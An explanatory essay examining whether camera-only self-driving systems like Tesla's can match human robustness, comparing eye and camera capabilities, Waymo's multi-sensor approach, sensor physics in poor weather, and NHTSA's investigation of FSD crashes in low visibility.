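# Whether Human-Equivalent Sensors Are Enough for Human-Level Robustness

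## The argument from human eyesight to camera-only driving

Camera-only driving is automated driving in which cameras are the car's only sensors for the outside world. Cameras are passive sensors that record the light reaching their lenses, so software has to work out distances from the images. Most rival designs add lidar and radar, which are active sensors that send out their own signals. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed from reflected radio waves. Tesla, the electric-car maker run by Elon Musk, is the best-known company to rely on cameras alone. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, uses cameras, lidar and radar.

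Engineers who leave out lidar and radar usually argue from people:

1. People drive acceptably well, and they do it with eyes and a brain.
2. Cameras capture at least what eyes capture.
3. A trained neural network (software that learns its behavior from examples instead of following hand-written rules) can do with that input what the brain does.

Therefore cameras suffice.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, although hearing also helps somewhat. (Waymo's cars carry microphones too, as its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov mentioned on the podcast Cheeky Pint.) The second is a claim about hardware, which engineers can check by measurement. The third is much harder to check because it covers both the software and the experience the software learned from. Trained networks have two known weaknesses that are relevant here. One is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in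 a model's training data and those it encounters in use. For example, a network that learned mostly on dry streets may do badly in snow. The other is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it, though people usually still read it correctly. The standard example is a stop sign with a few well-placed stickers.

### Musk's versions

Musk made the argument in October 2021, writing that "humans drive with eyes and biological neural nets," so cameras and "silicon neural nets" are the only way to a general solution (Business Insider, *Elon Musk reportedly demanded cameras over radar in self-driving cars*, 2021). The premise doesn't support the word "only", because the fact that people can drive using their eyes doesn't rule out other ways to drive.

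In a tweet that April, Musk had argued that "the entire road system is designed for biological neural nets with optical imagers," according to Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*. Lane markings, signs and brake lights are all meant to be seen, which is a good reason to put cameras on a car but a weak reason to leave out other sensors. Waymo uses cameras to read street signs and the colors of traffic lights, and still adds lidar and radar.

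Musk made his boldest version of the argument the same month, on an earnings call that CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Transformation From Automaker To A Leader In Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes. He called radar a crutch and said that vision alone could make a car "dramatically safer than the average person." He reasoned that eight cameras look in every direction at once, that three of them look forward at different focal distances, and that the computer processes what they record faster than a person could. This version strengthens the second premise from "at least what eyes capture" to "a good deal more," and it draws a stronger conclusion. Tesla stopped fitting radar to its North American Model 3 and Model Y the following month, over objections from some of its own engineers. Musk returned to the simpler analogy on the January 2025 earnings call, saying that people drive without shooting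 lasers out of their eyes.

### Camera-only cars on the road in 2026

For years the argument concerned driver assistance, the product Tesla sells to car owners, in which a person must supervise the software and take over when needed. Driverless operation is a far more demanding standard because nobody in the car is responsible for driving, so no one is there to catch the software's mistakes.

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with supervisors on board. On September 4, 2026, it launched public rides in the Cybercab (Moon 2026, *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides*). The Cybercab is a two-seater whose only outward-looking sensors are cameras. It has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger couldn't take over in an emergency. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports that it runs in Austin and Dallas and is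 due to start in Miami on December 10. Citing a crowd-sourced tracker, Kothari puts the whole Robotaxi fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles.

The 10 million miles in that title are Tesla's own count as of December 2, and the company did not say whether they include supervised driving. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that six weeks earlier Tesla had put its unsupervised total at nearly 2 million. If the other 8 million were all driverless, each of those 1,300 cars would have needed to average about 150 miles a day over the six weeks, which is possible for a busy taxi. But the cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry safety drivers, so the driverless total is probably lower than 10 million. Waymo's total was already above 200 million driverless miles in August.

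In October the service covered parts of six US metropolitan areas, and Lambert says it keeps to low-speed routes and largely avoids highways. Tesla aims to introduce unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only within the Robotaxi zones.

The weakest reading of the conclusion is true, since cars with only cameras already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. It is still unclear how wide a range of conditions they can handle and how low their failure rate can be made in those conditions. Night driving is one example. In early October, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., still an hour earlier than at launch, and Musk explained that the cars had trouble with pets in the dark. His example, quoted by Lambert (2026) in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, was "grey kittens on grey tarmac."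 A gray kitten on dark asphalt is hard for a camera to detect because it reflects little light and contrasts little with the background. Lambert takes Musk's remark as an admission that the cars need lidar. That may be right, but many human drivers would miss the kitten too. From the remark alone, we can't tell whether Tesla's cameras do worse than human eyes at night, or whether Tesla could be restricting its hours because it wants its cars to do better than people in the dark.

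### Dolgov's answer

Dolgov gave Waymo's reply in a talk at Y Combinator's Startup School. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes the central passage. He granted the first premise, that people drive with just their eyes, "so there's that proof of existence." He called cameras alone "a very reasonable way to go" for roughly matching human performance or building a driver-assistance product. But for full autonomy at a strongly superhuman level, he said, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early."

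He begins his case with what each sensor contributes. Cameras give high resolution and color, but darkness and glare degrade them. Lidar directly measures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Radar works through fog, rain and snow, and it measures velocity from the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when it bounces off a moving object. Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so they work as well in darkness or against a low sun as they do at noon.

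Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) describes recordings that Dolgov then showed. In one, from a Phoenix dust storm, the camera image is nearly blank while the lidar picks out a pedestrian at the roadside. Others show people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. Dolgov said the sensors are "not backups to each other." Each feeds its own encoder, the part of a network that turns raw readings into a form the rest can use. The system then merges the results into one estimate of the surroundings, which is called sensor fusion.

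One of his examples does look like a backup, though. A Waymo car caught a tree branch that its wipers couldn't shake off, and it drove itself to the depot on its remaining sensors. Engineers call this redundancy, which means having more than one way to do a safety-critical job so that a single failure is not a disaster. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) claims both redundancy and complementary strengths as benefits.

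The flattening curve is part of a wider point about reliability that Dolgov called an "exponential ladder of nines." A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three, so each added nine cuts failures tenfold. He estimated that each nine also takes about ten times as much effort as the one before. A demonstration may need one nine and a driver-assistance product a few, but a driverless car with children in the back needs many more. He warned against choosing the technology that improves fastest at the start, assuming that pace will continue, and then reaching a plateau below what the product requires. To the usual objection that lidar costs too much, he replied that Waymo is on its sixth generation of hardware, that each generation has cut the price drastically, and that anyone who bets against lidar because of today's prices is relying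 on figures that will soon be out of date.

Waymo, which sells the alternative, and Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, are not neutral sources, but the recordings do establish that in some scenes a camera records almost nothing useful while a lidar records a person. They don't show how often such scenes occur per million miles, so the level at which the curve flattens remains unknown. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, said that in training its models, Waymo found visibility far better with all three sensors than with one or more removed. "The AI can only make sense of what it sees," he said. This is relevant evidence, but a system designed around three sensors would be expected to perform worse without one, and the best possible camera-only system might be less impaired. Axios judged that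 Waymo's experience gives its argument weight without settling the debate.

### The best achievable error

Thirumalai's remark has an exact counterpart in statistics. Let $S$ stand for everything a car's sensors deliver, $Y$ for the true state of the road, and $f$ for any rule that turns sensor readings into driving decisions. A loss function $\ell$ assigns a cost to each decision given the true state, with a collision costing a lot and a needless stop a little. The best achievable error is the lowest average loss that any rule could reach:

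$$R^*(S) = \min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(S), Y)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the conditions the car meets, weighted by how often it meets them. The minimum is over every possible rule, including ones that no computer could execute and no training run would find. $R^*(S)$ therefore depends on the sensors, the conditions and the available maneuvers, so better software cannot lower it.

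Now add a second channel $T$, say a lidar. Every rule that uses $S$ alone is still available, since a rule that takes both inputs can ignore $T$. The minimum now runs over all the old rules plus some new ones, so it cannot go up:

$$R^*(S,T) \le R^*(S)$$

The two sides are equal when $T$ adds nothing that would improve a decision. Any real system $f$ has an actual error $R(f)$, at or above the best achievable one, and the difference is its processing gap:

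$$R(f) = R^*(S) + \text{processing gap}$$

Suppose that on one mile in 100 the road is so dark that the camera records the same black image whether or not a person is standing ahead, and that on one such mile in ten a person is there. Count a collision as a loss of 1, a needless emergency stop as 0.2 and a necessary stop as zero. Faced with the black image, a car that drives on loses 0.1 on average and a car that stops loses 0.18, so driving on is the better rule. Even with perfect decisions on the other 99 miles, the average loss cannot drop below 0.001 per mile. If a real network averages 0.003, the best achievable error accounts for 0.001 and the processing gap for the other 0.002. More training can remove only the processing gap. A lidar that always detected the person would reduce the best achievable error to zero. If the car could instead creep past safely, with a loss of 0.05 for the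 delay, the best achievable error would halve. A camera-only service can also reduce this error by driving slowly, which widens the choice of maneuvers, or by restricting its hours, which changes the mix of conditions.

The inequality applies only to the lowest achievable error. An extra sensor can still make an actual car perform worse if it widens the processing gap by more than it lowers that minimum. Musk described roughly this problem with radar in 2021, when he told followers that Tesla's vision software had become so good that the radar data was hurting it. His claim is compatible with the inequality, but it concerns the software Tesla had at the time and does not establish what radar could contribute to a system that used it well.

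Human driving fits into the same scheme. Write $H$ for what a driver's senses deliver. People's actual error also consists of a minimum plus a gap (they get tired, drunk and distracted), so

$$R^*(H) \le R_{\text{human}}$$

This is what the existence proof proves: some way of processing human inputs does at least as well as people do. It is an upper bound, and the true minimum could be far lower. For a car with camera inputs $C$ to match people, its own sum has to come in under the same figure:

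$$R^*(C) + \text{processing gap} \le R_{\text{human}}$$

To get from the first line to the second, the argument needs a comparison of $C$ with $H$. If software could use the camera data to reconstruct everything the eyes would have delivered, then $R^*(C)$ would be no higher than $R^*(H)$, because any method that works on the eyes' input would work on the reconstruction. The second premise, stated precisely, is that this reconstruction is possible, and human driving is no evidence for it. The argument also needs to establish the size of the network's processing gap, which the third premise addresses. Human driving shows that a brain with a lifetime of experience comes close enough to the minimum, but it doesn't show that the network does.

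Musk's stronger claim makes sense in these terms. If most of $R_{\text{human}}$ comes from inattention and poor judgment, a network that monitors the road continuously could make fewer errors than people even with somewhat worse inputs. Dolgov claims that $R^*(C)$ itself is higher than the error rate a driverless service needs. The existence proof cannot refute him, because it shows only that the minimum for human inputs is at most about the human error rate, and he is aiming well below that rate. But a flattening curve doesn't by itself prove him right. Progress can also stall because a lack of data, computing power or a better design keeps the processing gap from shrinking, and the two kinds of plateau look alike from outside.

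### Three meanings of "human-level"

How hard $R_{\text{human}}$ is to meet depends on which people it refers to. Musk's 2021 comparison was with the average person. An average over all driving includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or reading a text message, so it is the easiest of the usual standards to meet.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, requiring the government to set safety principles with the aim that self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." Such drivers have the same kind of eyes as everyone else, so their better record comes from attention, judgment and a willingness to slow down. Their lower error rate helps the camera-only argument because it is a tighter bound on $R^*(H)$, and so better evidence of how much eyesight can support. But comparing a network with careful drivers also removes most of the advantage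 it gets from being compared with people who aren't paying attention.

A third standard is to do no worse than people in each condition separately, including at night, in fog, in low sun, and on roads with misleading markings. A system can meet the first standard and fail this one badly. Suppose people have 1 crash per million miles in ordinary conditions and 4 in hard ones, and that hard conditions make up 5% of all miles. Their average is 1.15. A machine with rates of 0.5 and 8 averages about 0.88, which is roughly a quarter fewer crashes than people have. But in hard conditions it crashes twice as often as they do.

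Human-level robustness here means failing no more often than a stated human reference when conditions are unusual or hostile. A good overall average doesn't establish it, because good performance over ordinary miles can hide frequent failures in hard conditions. For the second premise to support human-level robustness, cameras would have to deliver what a driver needs from eyesight in the dark, in rain and against the sun, as well as on a clear afternoon.

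## What eyes deliver to a driver and what cameras deliver to a car

Sharpness is the easiest part of the second premise to check. Its usual unit is pixels per degree, the number of pixels that fit across one degree of the view. One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. A person with 20/20 vision can resolve details one sixtieth of a degree across, which corresponds to 60 pixels per degree.

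Many people see finer detail than that. *Resolution limit of the eye* (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, 2025) measured the finest pattern that each of 18 volunteers could detect as a display moved toward and away from them on motorized rails. When they looked straight at black-and-white patterns, the average limit was 94 pixels per degree, and some people reached 120. Blur from the eye's optics accounts for part of that limit. In *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola*, researchers corrected the blur with adaptive optics, and 16 participants resolved details of 20.6 to 28.5 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), or 126 to 175 pixels per degree. That is finer than the spacing of the eye's light-sensitive cells would predict, and tiny drifting eye movements account for the difference.

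All of this applies only at the point of gaze. Ashraf and colleagues found that, ten degrees away, sharpness falls by a factor of 2.3 and fine color detail by a factor of nearly five.

A camera's average resolution, in the same unit, is the width of its image in pixels divided by the width of its field of view. Tesla's Hardware 3 cars, introduced in 2019, have image sensors 1,280 pixels wide. Its Hardware 4 cars, which began shipping in 2023, have sensors about 2,900 pixels wide.

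| | Width of view | Pixels per degree |
|---|---|---|
| Eye, at the point of gaze | a degree or two | 60 (20/20) to 94 (measured average) |
| Eye, 10° away from it | | about 41 |
| Eye, 20° away from it | | 22 |
| Hardware 3, narrow forward camera | 35° | 37 |
| Hardware 3, main forward camera | 50° | 26 |
| Hardware 3, wide forward camera | 120° | 11 |
| Hardware 4, main forward camera | 50° | 58 |
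| Hardware 4, wide forward camera | 120° | 24 |

A pedestrian half a meter wide and 100 meters away spans about 17 pixels at 20/20 sharpness and in the newer main camera, but 7 in the older one. Most US states require 20/40 vision for an unrestricted license, equivalent to 30 pixels per degree. The newer main camera comfortably exceeds that, and the older one falls a little short. The camera figures are upper limits because lens blur and vibration remove some detail. Software can also discard detail. The first software for the newer cars shrank their images to the old size, and Tesla began using the full resolution only in December 2024.

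With enough pixels, a car's camera can match 20/20 vision straight ahead, though it still falls short of the sharpest eyes. The newer main camera is equally sharp across its whole view, and sharper than the eye beyond roughly five degrees from the point of gaze. *Sensor and Display Human Factors Based Design Constraints* estimates that a sensor would need about 14,400 by 24,000 pixels to match the eye's best sharpness everywhere at once. People get by with far less because they point the sharp part of the eye at whatever matters, but they miss things while looking elsewhere. A ring of cameras that covers all 360 degrees doesn't have that problem.

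### Bright light and darkness

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest parts of a scene that a sensor can register at once. Laboratory estimates for the eye are around 5,000 to 1 in a single glance, while automotive image sensors reach about 1 million to 1 by combining long and short exposures. An eye also needs several minutes to recover most of its sensitivity after going from sunlight into darkness, and about half an hour to recover all of it, while a camera can change its exposure within a few frames. A good camera should therefore see better than a driver at the mouth of a tunnel.

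At night the comparison is closer, because light itself is noisy. If a pixel receives $N$ photons on average, the actual count varies by about $\sqrt{N}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}$$

Eyes and cameras both measure brightness more precisely when they collect more light. A pixel that receives 10,000 photons measures brightness to within 1%, while one that receives 25 measures it only to within 20%. A young adult's pupil opens to about 7 millimeters in the dark. A 50-degree lens in front of a Hardware 3 sensor has a focal length of about 5 millimeters. If it is an f/2 lens, which is typical of fast lenses, its opening is about 2.6 millimeters wide and has a seventh of the pupil's area. But silicon registers more than half of the photons that reach it, while the eye uses perhaps one in ten, which nearly makes up for the lens's smaller opening. The eye also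 pools light for about a tenth of a second, roughly three times as long as a video frame, although a neural network can combine frames.

By this rough calculation, the eye and the camera are within a small factor of each other, too close to tell which would first detect Musk's gray kitten. Camera makers can make their cameras more sensitive. Tesla's Hardware 3 cameras, for instance, use clear filters in place of the usual green ones, which lets in more light but loses some color. Many image sensors also detect infrared light that people can't see, which an attacker can exploit.

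### Judging distance

Brains and networks both have to infer distances from images, and one way is to compare two views. Suppose two eyes or cameras are a distance $B$ apart, and both point at an object a much larger distance $Z$ ahead. The angle between their lines of sight is

$$\theta \approx \frac{B}{Z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Z \approx \frac{B}{\theta}$$

Differentiating shows how an error $\delta\theta$ in the angle becomes an error in the distance:

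$$\delta Z \approx \frac{B}{\theta^2}\,\delta\theta = \frac{Z^2\,\delta\theta}{B}$$

The error in judging distance by stereo vision grows with the square of the distance. Human eyes are about 0.065 meters apart, and a person with good stereo vision can detect an angular difference of about 20 arcseconds, or 0.000097 radians, between the two eyes' views. At 20 meters the error is $400 \times 0.000097 / 0.065$, or about 0.6 meters. At 100 meters it is about 15 meters, roughly three car lengths.

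A car's cameras can be farther apart than human eyes. Two cameras 1.2 meters apart, near the edges of the windshield, could measure distance much more precisely, according to the same formula. The table's camera figures are based on 58 pixels per degree and software that matches the two images to a quarter of a pixel, and its lidar figures are based on a timing error of a tenth of a nanosecond.

| Distance | Human eyes | Cameras 1.2 m apart | Lidar |
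|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.6 m | 0.03 m | 0.015 m |
| 50 m | 3.7 m | 0.16 m | 0.015 m |
| 100 m | 15 m | 0.6 m | 0.015 m |

A widely spaced camera pair is sensitive to misalignment, though. If heat or vibration twists one camera by a hundredth of a degree, the distance error at 100 meters grows by about 1.5 meters. Tesla's forward cameras sit close together behind the mirror, so they gain little from comparing two views to estimate distance.

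Lidar can measure the distance to an object before the software recognizes it. A pulse that returns after a time $t$ has traveled to the object and back at the speed of light $c$, so the distance is $Z = ct/2$. At 100 meters the round trip takes 667 nanoseconds. A timing error of a tenth of a nanosecond changes the measured distance by 1.5 centimeters, however far away the object is, as long as enough light comes back.

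Stereo vision is so poor at highway distances that drivers can't be relying on it much. They have other cues, including familiar size and the geometry of the road. A person who looks half as tall is about twice as far away, and if the driver's guess about the person's true height is off by 10%, the distance is off by 10% too. On flat ground, an observer at height $h$ looks down at an angle $\varphi$ below the horizon to the point where an object touches the road, and the object's distance is $Z \approx h/\varphi$. This has the same form as the stereo formula, but eye height, perhaps 1.2 meters in a car, replaces the 0.065 meters between the eyes. The estimate goes wrong on hills and when braking tips the nose of the car down. An error of a tenth of a degree in the horizon changes the estimated distance of an object at 50 meters by more than 3 meters.

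The third cue is motion, and it gives the driver something more useful than distance. A car of width $W$ at distance $Z$ fills an angle $\alpha \approx W/Z$. If the gap closes at speed $v$, that angle grows at the rate $Wv/Z^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\alpha}{d\alpha/dt} = \frac{Z}{v}$$

which is the time left before a collision. The width has dropped out, so a driver can judge when to brake without knowing how big the other car is or how far away.

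Networks can learn all of these cues from images paired with measured distances, but they don't necessarily learn the ones people use. Van Dijk and de Croon tested this in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (2019) by pasting cars into street scenes at various heights and sizes. The well-known network they studied most closely estimated distance almost entirely from how low the object sat in the picture and made little use of its apparent size. It sometimes missed unfamiliar objects unless they had a dark edge or shadow where they met the road. That network is old and small by today's standards, and a newer one with video from several cameras has much more information to use. Still, the experiment is a reason to test how a network estimates distances as well as how accurate its estimates are on ordinary roads.

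### What drivers have besides a fixed view

Drivers often say that driving is 90% visual. In a 1996 paper in the journal *Perception*, Michael Sivak looked for the evidence behind that figure. He agreed that vision probably dominates, but he found no measurements to support the number and no accepted way to measure a driver's information in percentages.

Studies of drivers who lack one of the usual inputs are more informative. Coppin and Peck compared the records of deaf and hearing drivers in California in the 1960s. Deaf men had more crashes than comparable hearing men, but there was no such difference among women. In 2010, Hickson and colleagues had older people drive around a closed course. Those with moderate or severe hearing loss drove worse than the others when they also had a distracting task. That suggests some of the impairment may come from the effort of coping with poor hearing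 rather than from missing horns and sirens. Overall, hearing seems to help drivers a little, but people can drive without it.

The evidence on one-eyed drivers fits the stereo calculation. McKnight, Shinar and Hilburn (1991) compared 40 truck drivers who had the use of one eye with 40 who had the use of both. The one-eyed drivers did worse in laboratory tests of depth perception, contrast and glare. On the road they kept their lanes, judged gaps and spotted hazards about as well as the others, although they had to get closer to read signs. They were working drivers who had had time to adapt, so the results don't show how someone who recently lost an eye would drive. But the study does show that a person can drive a truck competently without stereo vision, which is encouraging for cars whose cameras don't provide much of it either.

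Drivers also have senses of balance and touch. They feel the car slide, the steering go light on standing water and the tires cross a rumble strip. Cars measure much the same things with accelerometers, gyroscopes and wheel-speed sensors. Even Tesla supplements its cameras with sound. In Rev's transcript *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, Musk describes "a pure AI solution with cameras" and adds that the car will listen for sirens.

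The things drivers do to see better are harder to copy. They turn their heads, lean forward to look past a pillar, lower the sun visor and wipe the inside of the glass. These actions change what reaches their eyes. A fixed camera can't do any of this, though a carmaker can partly compensate with more cameras, washers and heaters. Tesla, for example, has added a camera in the front bumper that covers ground the windshield cameras can't.

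### How weather and light degrade each sensor

**Glare.** A bright light near the line of sight scatters inside the eye and spreads a veil over everything else. Vision scientists approximate its brightness as

$$L_v = \frac{10\,E}{\theta^2}$$

where $E$ is the light reaching the eye in lux, $\theta$ is the angle to the source in degrees, and $L_v$ is in candelas per square meter. An oncoming headlight that puts 1 lux on the eye from 3 degrees away adds about 1.1 candelas per square meter. A street-lit road at night has a brightness of about 1, so the headlight cuts the contrast of everything on it roughly in half. The effect is worse for older people, whose lenses scatter more.

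Camera lenses and dirty windshields scatter light too. In Teslas, plastics near the front camera can give off chemicals that leave a film on the glass. The release notes in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla expands the rollout of FSD v14.2.2.4 (2025.45.9)* list a new alert for this film, and Tesla changed the camera housing in January 2026. A lidar's filter admits only a narrow band around its laser's color, so sunlight mostly adds background noise and shortens its range. Sunlight has practically no effect on radar.

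**Fog.** The droplets in fog are typically several thousandths of a millimeter across, larger than the wavelengths of both visible light and lidar. They scatter both strongly. Contrast falls exponentially with distance:

$$C(Z) = C_0\,e^{-\sigma Z}$$

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5%, which makes $\sigma$ about 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with a visibility of 100 meters, an object 50 meters away keeps about 22% of its contrast for both an eye and a camera. A lidar pulse must cross the fog twice, so only about 5% of the usual light comes back. The lidar can still distinguish a car's echo from the fog's earlier echo, but it can't detect objects through dense fog. Automotive radar usually operates at 77 gigahertz, where the waves are about 4 millimeters long, hundreds of times larger than the droplets, and pass through the fog almost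 undisturbed.

Heavy rain weakens a 77-gigahertz radar signal by roughly 10 decibels per kilometer because raindrops are close in size to the radar's wavelength. For an object 100 meters away, this is a tolerable loss of about a third of the returning power. Cameras are affected more by drops on the glass than by drops in the air. A 4-millimeter drop blocks a third of a degree of view for a driver sitting 70 centimeters behind the windshield, but more than 4 degrees for a camera 5 centimeters behind it. The driver can also see around the drop by moving or using the other eye. Cameras on the side or back of the car have no wiper to clear the drops.

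**Dust, smoke and snow.** Dust and smoke scatter light much as fog does, so eyes, cameras and lidar can't see through a thick enough cloud. In a thinner one, lidar may still get a usable echo when the camera image is blank, as in Dolgov's dust-storm recording. Radar passes through dust and smoke. Snowflakes produce false lidar echoes, snow hides lane markings from eyes, cameras and lidar, and wet snow on a radar's cover can block its signal.

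At night, eyes and cameras depend on headlights, whose light weakens with distance and leaves the sides of the road dark. Lidar and radar don't need headlights.

A camera therefore fails in mostly the same weather as an eye. This makes bad weather a weaker objection to the second premise than critics of camera-only driving sometimes suggest, at least if the glass is clean. But to match a careful driver in fog, a network would also need to notice the fog and slow down.

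### The US investigation of Tesla's warnings

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA had reports of four crashes in which cars using FSD had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

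On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which could lead it to seek a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). By then the case included nine crashes, still with one death. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect ordinary conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before impact, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

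The fatal crash took place on November 28, 2023. Tesla filed its report on June 27, 2024, and began work the next day on an update to its detection of poor visibility. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labeling, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has opened an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and is looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

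The nine crashes show a particular failure, in which the software carried on after its input had become unreliable and gave the person supervising it too little warning. Nine crashes in a fleet that size don't give a crash rate, and they can't show that cameras do worse than eyes, because each car also had a person in the driver's seat. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that radar would have detected obstacles the cameras could not. That is very plausible for a moving vehicle ahead, since cars reflect radar strongly and glare and dust hardly affect the signal. It is less certain for a stopped vehicle, because many older automotive radars filter out stationary echoes to avoid braking for signs and bridges.

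Tesla's public answer to the glare problem is "photon counting". On its April 2025 earnings call, the company said it had made a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. Musk said the network takes the sensor's readings directly, bypassing the image signal processor, which normally turns them into a picture for people to look at.

This is partly right. The processor compresses a huge range of brightness into a small one and permanently discards some detail, so a picture that looks washed out to a person may come from raw readings that still contain a pedestrian. (The name is loose, because an ordinary image sensor accumulates electric charge and doesn't count photons one at a time.) But "eliminates" is too strong, because glare adds noise to the raw readings too. If a pedestrian's coat produces 1,000 electrons in a pixel during one exposure and the road behind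 produces 1,300, the random variation is about 34, so the difference of 300 is nearly nine times the noise. If glare adds 8,000 electrons to both, the difference is still 300, but the noise grows to about 96 and the ratio falls to about three. If the pixel can hold only 10,000 electrons, a little more stray light fills it whether it is imaging the coat or the road, and the difference disappears. Using raw readings instead of a processed picture can lower the best achievable error, but it can't restore information that never reached the pixel or that overflowed it, and it does little about thick fog.

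In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, NHTSA asked Tesla for a technical description of photon counting, a list of the cars and software versions that have it, and all of its tests in reduced visibility. It also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would test the second premise far better than anything either side has said in public.

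Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects it directly to Tesla's decision to remove radar. NHTSA links the document to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system, but we can't tell from the title alone whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA later extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those for the photon-counting tests and the radar material, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

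### Noticing that one cannot see

The defect NHTSA alleges is a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. Detecting that state is a separate ability from seeing the road. If a camera records only gray, software can't find a stopped truck in the image, but it can still recognize that the image is gray.

The value of that knowledge is easy to calculate. A car traveling at speed $v$, with a reaction time $t$ and braking deceleration $a$, needs a distance of

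$$D = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 meters per second squared, a driver who can see 50 meters can safely go about 40 mph. One who can see 100 meters can go about 63 mph. Now suppose that visibility is 50 meters and the driver believes it is 100. When a stopped truck appears, the car covers 42 of the 50 meters before the brakes engage, and it hits the truck at about 59 mph. The eyesight is the same in both cases, and only the driver's estimate of it has changed.

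People aren't especially good at judging how much poor visibility impairs their sight either. Leibowitz and Owens argued in 1977 that darkness impairs object recognition much more than steering, so drivers who can easily stay in their lane don't notice how much they are missing. The evidence on fog is mixed. An early simulator study found that drivers sped up when contrast fell because they felt they were going slower than they were. Pretto and colleagues (2012) simulated fog more realistically, making it thicker with distance, and found that drivers overestimated their speed and slowed down.

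For a machine, detecting poor visibility is a classification problem with two kinds of error. A detector that is too sensitive causes needless alerts or braking, and one that isn't sensitive enough fails to warn the driver in fog. In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for counts of both kinds of error and for details of any change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in low visibility. It also asked why Tesla changed the color of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Fewer false alarms may keep drivers from ignoring real ones, so the change isn't necessarily a mistake, but a silent yellow message is easy to miss. NHTSA also quoted Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions," which is unlikely to encourage owners to watch for conditions in which it can't.

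A warning is no use in a driverless car, so the car itself has to slow down, pull over or decline the trip. Some of Tesla's supervised software already does part of this. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions* (2025) describes an owner's drive through a downpour in which the car capped its speed and displayed a message about poor road conditions. According to release notes reproduced by Tesla Oracle, the later version 14.2.2.4 can make driver-attention monitoring more sensitive depending on camera visibility. The notes for version 14.3.9, in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6*, list an upgrade to the network's vision encoder for "rare and low-visibility scenarios", but don't include a figure for how often the software still fails to recognize such a scenario.

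## How people and models read the same difficult images

The third premise is that a trained network can do with camera images what a brain does with the eyes' input. The cleanest way to test this is to show people and networks the same pictures. Both then have the same best achievable error, so whichever makes more mistakes has the larger processing gap. In most such tests, people and networks name the object in a photograph that has been made hard to read by blurring, scrambling or added noise.

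### Distorted photographs from 2018 to 2025

People used to be much better than models at recognizing difficult images. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known networks that had learned from ordinary photographs. The test used photographs of 16 everyday things, such as dogs, cars and chairs, degraded in twelve ways. People in a laboratory saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to cut short any further processing, and gave 82,880 answers in total. The networks did about as well as people when the pictures lost their color and only slightly worse at low contrast, but much worse with blur, rotation or random noise. One of the networks, ResNet-152, labeled nearly every very noisy picture a bottle.

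Training on distorted pictures helped, but only with the distortions in the training set. A network trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, which makes each pixel randomly lighter or darker. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. This is an unusually clear case of distribution shift, and Geirhos and colleagues used the example of confetti to explain why it matters for self-driving cars. Someone who has never stood in a shower of confetti can still recognize what is behind it, and a self-driving car should be able to do the same.

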